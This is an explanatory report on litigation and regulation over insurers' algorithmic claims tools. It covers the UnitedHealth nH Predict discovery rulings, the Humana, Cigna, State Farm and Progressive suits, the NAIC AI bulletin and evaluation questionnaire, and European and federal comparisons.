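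In September 2025, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused to split discovery into one stage for the named patients and another for the rest of the class. The court reasoned that the plan would have saved work only if UnitedHealth won the first stage, and that otherwise both sides would have had to go through discovery twice. Many records also bear on both groups, so the parties would have kept arguing about which stage each record belonged to. The refusal was important because eight cases can't show whether coverage tends to end on the day nH Predict projects, which would take records on hundreds of patients.

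The patients then asked for records in seven categories, and Elkins ruled on them on March 9, 2026. The main results were these:

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | Documents on how it works, its goals and expected benefits, and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions; the names of the people who developed and approved it | Its data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines behind it |
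| Claims handling | Policies and training for skilled nursing facilities since 2017 | Policies for rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals; analyses of compliance with accepted medical standards |
| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and on projected savings | Companywide value, revenue and profits |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | The same records for other naviHealth employees |
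| Oversight | The AI review board's work on nH Predict and the names of its members | – |
| Investigations | Records from government investigations of AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of its other algorithms and AI tools |

UnitedHealth objected to producing records from before July 2019, when it says it began using nH Predict. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required the older records because a change in training, incentives or discipline after UnitedHealth adopted the tool would be evidence of how the company used it. The Senate's denial figures raised the same question but could not separate the effect of nH Predict from that of UnitedHealth's other changes. Internal messages from 2019 might help distinguish them.

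Elkins limited the order to fit the contract claims, reasoning that the source code and data are irrelevant if the only issue is whether software replaced physicians. The patients can therefore learn what managers wanted nH Predict to do, but they can't run the tool on old cases to see how often it is wrong. A jury could find that UnitedHealth broke its promise without the tool's error rate becoming known. The error rate might still come out, because UnitedHealth must produce documents that analyze nH Predict, including any accuracy tests it ran.

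The records have come slowly. UnitedHealth asked for more time because some of them were nearly nine years old, and the court gave it until April 29, according to InsuranceNewsNet. In May the company asked for another short extension, which the patients did not oppose (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time*, 2026). As of August 10, neither side had questioned any witness under oath about the facts.

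### Proving a loss for thousands of patients

The suit is still a proposed class action. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until December 31, 2026, to ask the court to certify the class, and set trial for around December 6, 2027. In September Elkins gave the patients another month for their expert evidence and asked both sides to propose new dates for the other steps, so the whole schedule may be delayed.

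To certify a class, a court generally needs an important question that has the same answer for every member. One such question is whether UnitedHealth had a policy of following nH Predict. STAT reported a target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, which would help the patients show that it did. UnitedHealth can reply that a medical director looked at each patient's records, so a court would have to go through the cases one at a time to tell whether software replaced the doctor.

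Causation is harder to prove for a group. Even if UnitedHealth broke its promise, a patient loses benefits only if a proper review would have continued her coverage. Suppose the class includes 1,000 patients whose coverage ended under the tool's influence, and independent physicians would have ended it on the same day for 870 of them. Only 130 patients lost benefits, and the court would need all 1,000 medical records to identify them. (The 13% is the share of prior authorization denials that the inspector general found to be wrong in 2019. The share for nursing-home stays could be very different.)

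The patients' second theory of damages avoids this problem. They argue that every member overpaid, because a plan in which software decides is worth less than the plan UnitedHealth promised. If the broken promise reduced the value of each plan by $20 a year, 100,000 members would have lost $2 million a year, whether or not UnitedHealth denied them anything. Someone would still have to put a price on the promise, and UnitedHealth points out that many members pay no premium.

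Each year a Medicare Advantage plan sends CMS a bid with its projected cost per member, and CMS approves or rejects it. In March 2026, the patients suing UnitedHealth asked for all of its bids since 2017. By UnitedHealth's account, their lawyers said the company had misled CMS and so obtained rates that were too high. In August, the company asked to add a defense under the filed-rate doctrine, which bars common-law claims that challenge prices a regulator has approved. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) says the patients had only recently revealed their theory.

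The patients objected that UnitedHealth had missed the deadline for new defenses by more than a year. According to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026), they had alleged overpayment in their first complaint and mentioned a "price premium" in July 2024. They also said that if they had known of the defense, they would have sought evidence on what UnitedHealth told regulators and whether anyone reviewed it. That evidence matters because the same court had earlier held that the doctrine did not protect a practice the insurer had never disclosed to its regulator.

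Elkins allowed the new defense on September 1 (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026), and UnitedHealth filed its amended answer three days later. She did not decide whether the doctrine applies. If it does, the patients could still try to recover the cost of care that UnitedHealth should have covered, but they would probably have to prove that loss case by case. The defense could therefore defeat the theory of damages that best suits a class action.

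Delay is also a barrier because the patients are old and ill. One patient, William Hull, died in February 2026, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Party* (2026). Five of the eight named plaintiffs listed in UnitedHealth's September answer are now the estates of people who have died.

### Similar claims against Humana and Cigna

In *Barrows v. Humana*, Kentucky patients challenge the same tool. Humana's written promise is vaguer than UnitedHealth's. The patients rely on a statement that the company would "work with" their doctors to help them get "the most appropriate care", according to Humana's *Defendant's Post-Argument Supplemental Brief in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients have conceded that federal law displaced three of their claims.

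According to the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, Humana argued that the patients had not finished their appeals, that they had sued the wrong company and that federal law also displaced their remaining claims. On August 15, 2025, Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings let the patients proceed with claims of fraud, unjust enrichment, breach of contract and breach of good faith. These claims rest on Humana's alleged failure to tell members that it used AI to make coverage decisions, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025). Mealey's (2025) reports that the claims survived because they mostly concern whether the contract permits AI in the review process and do not require the court to decide what Medicare covers.

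The unjust enrichment claim survived in Kentucky but not in Minnesota. The Minnesota claim concerned medical payments that UnitedHealth owed, so the court would have had to consider Medicare's coverage rules. A claim that a company kept members' money while hiding how it made decisions can avoid those rules. A complaint's framing can therefore decide whether it survives, though neither ruling binds other courts. The Kentucky patients may still find it harder to prove their case, because it is difficult to show that a company failed to "work with" doctors, and fraud generally requires proof that Humana knowingly misled people. The court set a schedule for the case in October 2025.

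*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* concerns PxDx and employer health plans, so the obstacle is ERISA rather than the Medicare Act. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed. The plans assigned the judgment of medical necessity to a medical director, and Drozd found it plausible that Cigna had acted unreasonably by treating an automated match of codes, signed in bulk, as that judgment. As in *Lokken*, patients could challenge the use of software because of how the insurer itself had described who decides. A *Minute Order* (2026) gave the patients until October 15 to request class certification and Cigna until December 23 to oppose it. The final briefs are due in February 2027, so a decision on the class is unlikely before then.

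An older case that did not involve AI suggests a broader way to challenge such systems. In *Wit v. United Behavioral Health*, which began in 2014, patients objected to the written guidelines a UnitedHealth company used to decide on mental health and addiction treatment. A judge ruled for them after a trial in 2019, and an appeals court later reversed part of the decision. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) stated in February that the company acts as a fiduciary when it develops its guidelines, which means it must develop them carefully and solely in the patients' interests.

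If courts applied the same duty to Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses, patients could challenge which diagnoses it includes. How long a doctor spent on each denial would then matter less. ProPublica reported that Cigna had estimated the savings from adding a test to PxDx, and such an estimate would be useful evidence. But *Wit* has lasted almost 12 years, and ERISA would still prevent most patients from recovering compensation for harm to their health.

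### Race and home insurance claims at State Farm

Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm in December 2022 after a dispute over hail damage to her roof. She alleges that the company's methods for screening claims, including fraud-detection software, subject Black customers to more suspicion and delay. Her main evidence is a YouGov survey of 648 white and 151 Black State Farm customers in the Midwest. The Black customers were 39% more likely to report having to send extra paperwork before the company paid.

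The survey's sample is small but large enough to detect a difference of that size. If 40% of white customers and 56% of Black customers had to send extra paperwork, the gap would be 16 points, with a margin of error of about nine. The survey is weaker evidence of the cause, because it relies on customers' memories and a difference in the kind or size of their claims could explain some of the gap. It also can't show whether software, adjusters or both were responsible. An analyst could answer these questions by using State Farm's records to compare similar claims from the same storms.

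Huskey's case relies on the federal Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can sue under the act over disparate impact, so Huskey does not have to prove that State Farm meant to discriminate, but she must identify a policy that causes the disparity. In September 2023 Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer found her allegations about automated screening specific enough for the case to continue. The judge allowed a claim under the act's ban on discrimination in services connected with housing and dismissed claims under two other provisions. She ruled only on the complaint and did not decide whether State Farm treats Black customers worse.

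Federal policy has since turned against this kind of claim. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority. The order can't repeal the Fair Housing Act or overrule the Supreme Court, so homeowners can still sue, but they can expect less help from federal agencies. That makes private lawsuits more important for testing the theory. A case like Huskey's could also fill a gap in Colorado, where the statute covers discrimination in claims but the state has no test for it.

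### Car valuations and the limits of a shared tool

A class action may not be easy to bring even when an insurer's software treated every customer alike, though plaintiffs often assume it will be. *Drummond v. Progressive* shows why. When Progressive declared a car a total loss, it used software that looked up the advertised prices of similar cars and reduced them, on the theory that buyers negotiate. Customers said the reduction was unjustified and lowered their payments.

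In July 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that customers could not sue as a class over the software used to value their cars. Their policies promised the actual cash value of the car but not any particular method of calculating it, so a customer could receive that value even if the method was flawed. Suppose Dana's car is worth $10,000. If the software finds similar cars advertised at $10,000 and subtracts 5%, the insurer pays her $9,500, $500 too little. If it finds them advertised at $10,600 and subtracts the same 5%, the insurer pays her $10,070, and she has lost nothing. A court would have to value each car to know which customers had a claim.

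The patients suing UnitedHealth and Cigna are in a better position on this point because they rely on promises about who would decide their claims. A company can break such a promise to every patient in the same way, regardless of whether each claim should have been approved. But the patients will face the same problem as in Drummond when they try to prove how much money they lost from the breach. A regulator may therefore be able to correct a flawed valuation method more easily than a court can, since a regulator does not have to show that each customer lost money.

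### Records that only a lawsuit brings out

Discovery can make public evidence that appeals and regulators usually don't: what managers wanted from a tool, how they paid and disciplined staff, and what those staff say under oath. An appeal reviewer sees one patient's file. Regulators can demand internal records but often keep them confidential, as Colorado does with insurers' reports on their models. UnitedHealth's most detailed public account of how its coordinators use nH Predict appears to be a court filing opposing the patients' request for more records.

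But discovery does not automatically make records public. Companies commonly hand them over on condition that the other side keep them secret, and the public sees mainly what the parties file openly or use at trial. If UnitedHealth settled before that happened, the AI review board's documents might never come out. A settlement would also usually include no admission of wrongdoing, leaving the central factual question open.

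If a contract requires arbitration, the parties take their dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court, usually one at a time and without a public record. In a suit over how insurers reprice medical bills, a court sent three of the five named plaintiffs to arbitration in March 2026, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendant UnitedHealth's Answer* (2026). Their claims in court are now on hold. An arbitrator might award them money, but other people with the same complaint would be unlikely to learn what the evidence showed.

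Suits over car, home and business insurance could reveal more about the software than *Lokken* will. The Medicare Act does not apply to them, so in many states customers can sue for bad faith. The court then has to decide whether the insurer handled the claim reasonably, which makes the model's data and settings relevant. In Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, lawyers at Cohen Ziffer advise policyholders to ask for the data insurers used to train their AI. They argue that evidence that the software was designed to optimize payouts may strengthen a bad faith claim.

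An insurer will probably object that this material is a trade secret or belongs to a vendor, and a court can respond by allowing only the other side's experts to see it. Those experts are too expensive for a customer disputing a claim over a dented car, so the first customers to test a claims model in court are likely to be businesses with large losses or groups of customers certified as a class.

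## What regulators ask insurers to show

A state insurance department can open an examination and demand an insurer's internal records without a lawsuit. In a market conduct examination, regulators check how a company treats its customers, often by reading a sample of claim files. In a financial examination, they check whether it can pay what it owes. To bring AI into these examinations, the NAIC has written a bulletin on the controls insurers should have and a questionnaire about those controls.

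### The model bulletin of December 2023

A bulletin is a regulator's statement of how existing law applies, so it adds no new prohibitions. The NAIC's model bulletin, adopted on December 4, 2023, rests on state versions of five model acts, which cover unfair trade practices, claims settlement, corporate governance, property and casualty rates, and market conduct. *What New Conn. Insurance Bulletin Means For Data And AI* (Retersdorf, Dubin and Privitera, 2024) notes that Connecticut's version stresses the state's power to regulate AI through its existing statutes. An insurer whose software denies valid claims can therefore break the same law as one whose adjusters deny them. But to fine the insurer, a regulator generally has to prove that it broke one of those laws, not just that it departed from the bulletin.

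The bulletin's main expectation is a written AIS Program for systems that make or support decisions in regulated insurance practices. The program should follow each system from design to retirement and include:

- senior managers who run the program and answer to the board or a board committee;
- an approval process for new systems and an inventory of models;
- checks on data quality, bias, validation and model drift;
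- due diligence on vendors;
- a process for telling affected consumers that AI is in use.

The insurer decides how strict these controls are. They should match its own assessment of the risk to consumers, which depends on the kind of decision, the possible harm, how involved humans are in the decision, how well the insurer can explain the outcome, and how heavily it relies on vendors.

The bulletin is even weaker on testing. It encourages insurers to test for errors, bias and unfair discrimination, but sets no method, schedule or acceptable error rate. It also lets insurers show in other ways that they comply with the law. A company that plants wrong denials in its reviewers' work every month and one that relies on a short policy document could both say they follow the bulletin.

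An insurer stays responsible for decisions it makes with a vendor's product. Its contracts should give it audit rights and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators, but only "where appropriate and available", and a vendor with few competitors can refuse these terms.

Regulators also disagreed about the word "bias" in the NAIC's AI bulletin. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*, the consumer advocate Birny Birnbaum proposed replacing it with "unfair discrimination" in all five places it appeared. Doug Ommen, Iowa's commissioner, suggested deleting the word because regulators had not agreed on a definition. Iowa abstained in the committee vote, then adopted the bulletin 11 months after the NAIC did. InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers* reports that consumer advocates were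 disappointed that the text left out parts of the NAIC's earlier AI principles on discrimination.

### Which states have adopted it

By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to a list from NAIC (2026). California, Colorado, New York and Texas are listed separately because they have their own rules or guidance. The figure of nearly 30 adopting states, often cited in 2025, probably included those four.

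Florida appears in neither group, so none of the four most populous states has adopted the bulletin. The states' own documents are also not equivalent to it. Texas issued its guidance in September 2020 and California in June 2022, both before ChatGPT's release.

Some states are going further than the bulletin. Connecticut added an annual certification, according to Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024). It has now proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, along with mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions, according to Rodriguez's *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (December 4, 2026). The bulletin only encourages testing, so Connecticut would go well beyond it by making testing compulsory.

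California is still surveying insurers about their AI, its governance and their vendors, with responses due by December 30, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The state's insurance department will hold a public workshop on December 15 and then decide whether it needs new safeguards. California will also require insurers to assess how AI could affect their long-term finances, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026), but this rule protects customers from an insurer's collapse and does not address wrong denials.

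The NAIC has discussed a model law on AI, which would bind insurers in any state that enacted it. Ommen called further rules premature and argued that regulators should first use the questionnaire to learn what companies are doing.

### The questionnaire, exhibit by exhibit

The questionnaire is now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. According to PYMNTS, regulators dropped its earlier name, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, to reduce confusion about its purpose. The supplement has four exhibits, and a regulator may use all, some or none of them. The details here come from version 5.0, which the NAIC published for comment around the start of September 2026.

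In Exhibit A, the insurer fills in a grid covering 13 areas of its business, such as underwriting, claims and prior authorization. For each area, it reports how many AI systems it uses and how many are new. It also counts the models that directly affect consumers and those that materially affect its finances, with separate columns for generalized linear models, generative or agentic models, and all others. The insurer also submits an inventory that lists each model's use, risk level, and effects on consumers and finances.

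The grid counts models, which can be a poor guide to how many people they affect. An insurer with one model that screens two million claims enters 1, while an insurer with a dozen little-used chatbots may enter 12.

The definitions could also let insurers omit important tools. A state-regulated insurer that used a tool like nH Predict and described it as a planning aid could include it in the total but leave it out of the consumer columns, which exclude systems that only support a person. A lookup table like Cigna's PxDx might not count as a model, because version 5.0 defines an AI model as something that learns from data.

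Exhibit B covers the AIS Program, as either a narrative or a checklist. The checklist has 16 items on how the insurer handles matters such as unfair trade practices, employee training, vendors and consumer complaints. For each item, the insurer names the document and page that cover it. An examiner can use the checklist to spot missing policies quickly, but not to confirm that anyone follows the existing ones.

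The narrative version has better questions. For systems that directly affect consumers, the insurer must discuss whether a human is in the loop, whether volumes are high, how it finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. If a company says a doctor reviews every denial but halved the number of doctors when it installed the software, the examiner has good reason to ask how long each review takes.

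In Exhibit C, the insurer answers 15 questions about each high-risk model. They cover the model's version, developer and limits, whether it supports, augments or automates decisions, how the insurer tests it, and when it was last tested. The last question covers regulatory action over the model, from informal agreements to fines. No question covers the model's error rate, its overturn rate or the number of denials it contributed to.

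Exhibit D lists 24 kinds of data, including aerial images, income, voice analysis and social media, with a row for others the regulator specifies. For each kind, the insurer explains how its models use the data and names any outside supplier. The exhibit could show that an insurer buys roof images from a certain vendor, but not that the vendor photographed the neighbor's roof. It could also show that a model uses ZIP codes, but not whether they act as a proxy for race.

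### What an examiner could find

The insurer sets the criteria for "high-risk", so it largely decides which models an examiner sees in detail. In Version 5.0, regulators limit this discretion by asking for inherent risk, the risk before any controls, so an insurer should not be able to rate a denial tool as low-risk just because a doctor signs the denials.

But the draft defines inherent risk as the risk of "economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting", so a denial tool can rank near the bottom for risk, as it can under the banking guidance. The inventory also has a separate question about each model's effect on consumers, and an examiner could use the answer to request Exhibit C for a model the company rated low-risk.

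The term "adverse consumer outcome" causes a similar problem. The draft defines it as a decision that harms a consumer in a way that violates insurance standards, so a company that believes all its denials are lawful can answer that it has none.

The answers can still expose contradictions. If a company says it put a model into use in March and last tested it in January, it has not tested the model since launch. If it describes its error-checking process but can't name one error the process found, it may not be carrying out the process. Answers from several insurers could also reveal that they depend on the same vendor.

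Examiners have to read files to find out whether decisions are right, and the error rate they find depends on which files they sample. The NAIC's market regulation handbook uses 7% as its benchmark error rate for claims. If an insurer denies 8% of claims and 13% of those denials are wrong, a random sample of 100 claims would include about eight denials and one wrong denial, an error rate of 1%. A sample of 100 denials would include about 13 errors, nearly twice the benchmark.

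She could also sample only the denials that a particular model contributed to, then compare them with the other denials. This is probably the best use of the Supplement, because she can learn from the inventory which tools to look for in the files. States can also add questions, and the most useful would be about each tool's overturn rate and the results of any test with planted errors.

### The 12-state pilot

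The pilot began in March 2026, according to NAIC committee records (2026). The participating states are California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Before the pilot began, Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that regulators expected ten companies to take part.

States mostly questioned insurers based in their own state, according to Bressler's *Technological Advancements Are Top of Mind at the NAIC* (2026). Some states used the questions in a market conduct or financial examination they had already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire. Regulators met almost weekly to compare experiences, and surveyed the insurers about theirs.

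These surveys can show whether the questions are clear and how much work they cause, but not whether the questionnaire finds wrong decisions. To test that, a state would have to compare the problems suggested by a company's responses with those independent reviewers found in its files. Outsiders can't make that comparison because regulators keep companies' responses confidential.

The pilot and industry comments led to many changes in version 5.0. NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* lists them: an explicit request for a model inventory, separate columns for GLMs, page references in the checklist, and new questions on explainability and on how insurers oversee vendors' models. The life insurers' July request to exclude GLMs shows that companies already read the previous version as covering them, although Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* presents the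 changes as widening the scope.

Regulators planned two more drafts, with a vote on version 7.0 at the NAIC's Fall National Meeting in Dallas from November 14 to 17. As of early December, public accounts did not show whether they had adopted it.

### What the industry objects to

Trade groups complain that the exhibits are optional for regulators but not for companies, which have to answer once a department cites its examination authority. They also say that the scope is unclear and that regulators could use the answers to penalize companies.

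Regulators say the questionnaire is meant for use within existing examinations, according to NOLHGA (2026), the national organization of life and health insurance guaranty associations. PYMNTS reports that it is not a certification, rating system or new law. Yet lawyers quoted in Mondaq's *What to Do If You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* call a pilot request "a de facto early exam-style inquiry" that may influence what regulators examine. Under the draft, regulators are to let the responses affect the timing and extent of further work, which supports the lawyers' reading.

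The companies are right that they must answer the questionnaire and that their answers may be used against them. The same is true of any examination, and a questionnaire that could never lead to a penalty would give a careless insurer little reason to improve.

The complaint about scope was stronger, and regulators accepted part of it. The American Council of Life Insurers made these requests about version 4.0 in July:

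| Request | Version 5.0 |
|---|---|
| Drop legal work and services to agents from Exhibit A, or narrow the latter | Neither area appears |
| Define "AI model" | Defined |
| Limit "other" areas to those with a consumer or financial impact | Adopted almost word for word |
| Exclude fixed rules and formulas | No explicit exclusion, but an AI model must learn from data |
| Exclude GLMs and similar transparent models | Refused |
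| Delete Exhibit D, or limit it to high-risk systems | Kept, without that limit |

The Council also wanted companies to be able to send the same answers to several states. Under Version 5.0, regulators may accept an earlier submission if it is still current, which saves work without hiding anything from them. The Council objected that the data questions in Exhibit D are burdensome and overlap with other NAIC projects. In NAIC's *Combined Comments AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0*, it suggested leaving the questions to the group that works on privacy. But privacy rules mainly govern whether a company may hold data, and an examiner also needs to know how a model uses the data.

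### A registry for vendors

Even a complete questionnaire tells regulators only what the insurer knows about a vendor's model, and the insurer may not know how the model works. Another NAIC group has therefore proposed that companies supplying data and models to insurers register with regulators. A department could then question the vendor directly. If 30 insurers use the same roof-scoring model, the department could make one inquiry to the vendor instead of collecting partial answers from all 30.

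The registry group has had to decide which third parties to include. The model bulletin defines a third party as any outside organization that provides services, data or other resources related to AI, which could cover a cloud company that only rents out servers. The group's definition is much more detailed, according to NOLHGA (2025).

The registry remains a proposal, and it would cover only property and casualty pricing and underwriting, leaving out the health insurance tools at issue in the best-known lawsuits. Regulators would learn from registration that a model exists, but not whether it works, so the registry's value depends on whether departments have staff who can test the model.

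### Penalties for software errors

In 2010 Allstate agreed to pay $10 million after regulators from several states examined its use of Colossus, a program for valuing injury claims. The regulators criticized how the company managed the software. They did not need a law on AI to act, which supports the NAIC's view that existing statutes are enough.

More recent cases are hard to identify. A department that finds a wrongly denied claim can cite the claims settlement law whether a person or a program made the mistake, so its order may not mention AI. Few or no published penalties for AI could mean that insurers' tools work well, that examiners haven't looked, or that the orders don't name the software. Departments could settle this by recording, for each violation, whether a model contributed to it.

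### How European supervision compares

The EU's AI Act classifies AI that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their data, keep technical documentation and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Insurers must also assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. These requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027.

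The category leaves out car and home insurance and does not list private insurers' claims decisions, so a European Dana would get none of these protections for her car premium or her claim for the dented door. Providers of insurance systems also assess their own compliance, without an outside certifier, so European supervisors will face much the same problem as American examiners.

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published an opinion in August 2025 on insurance AI outside the high-risk category. The opinion explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies and, like the NAIC bulletin, creates no new duties. It covers fairness, data, records, explanations, human oversight and accuracy. EIOPA expects stricter controls where the risk is greater.

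American life insurers have argued for leaving GLMs out of the Supplement, citing EIOPA's analysis that the risks of these models come mainly from governance and business practices rather than from the type of model. That analysis seems a better reason to include GLMs, since the Supplement's questions are about governance and business practices.

### Federal attempts to override state rules

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Six months later, Congress had stalled and states were increasingly passing such laws anyway, according to *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026). An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the federal government has to win in court or persuade Congress to act.

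State insurance rules have extra protection from federal law. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute generally does not displace a state law regulating the business of insurance unless the federal statute specifically relates to insurance. A general federal ban on state AI rules might therefore leave the model bulletin, the Supplement and Colorado's law on insurers' algorithms in place. Congress could remove that protection by naming insurance in the ban.

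The protection is less certain for rules aimed at software companies. A vendor that sells the same model to banks and insurers could argue that a state registry regulates its technology, not the business of insurance. If the vendor won, regulators would again have to get information about the model from the insurers that buy it.
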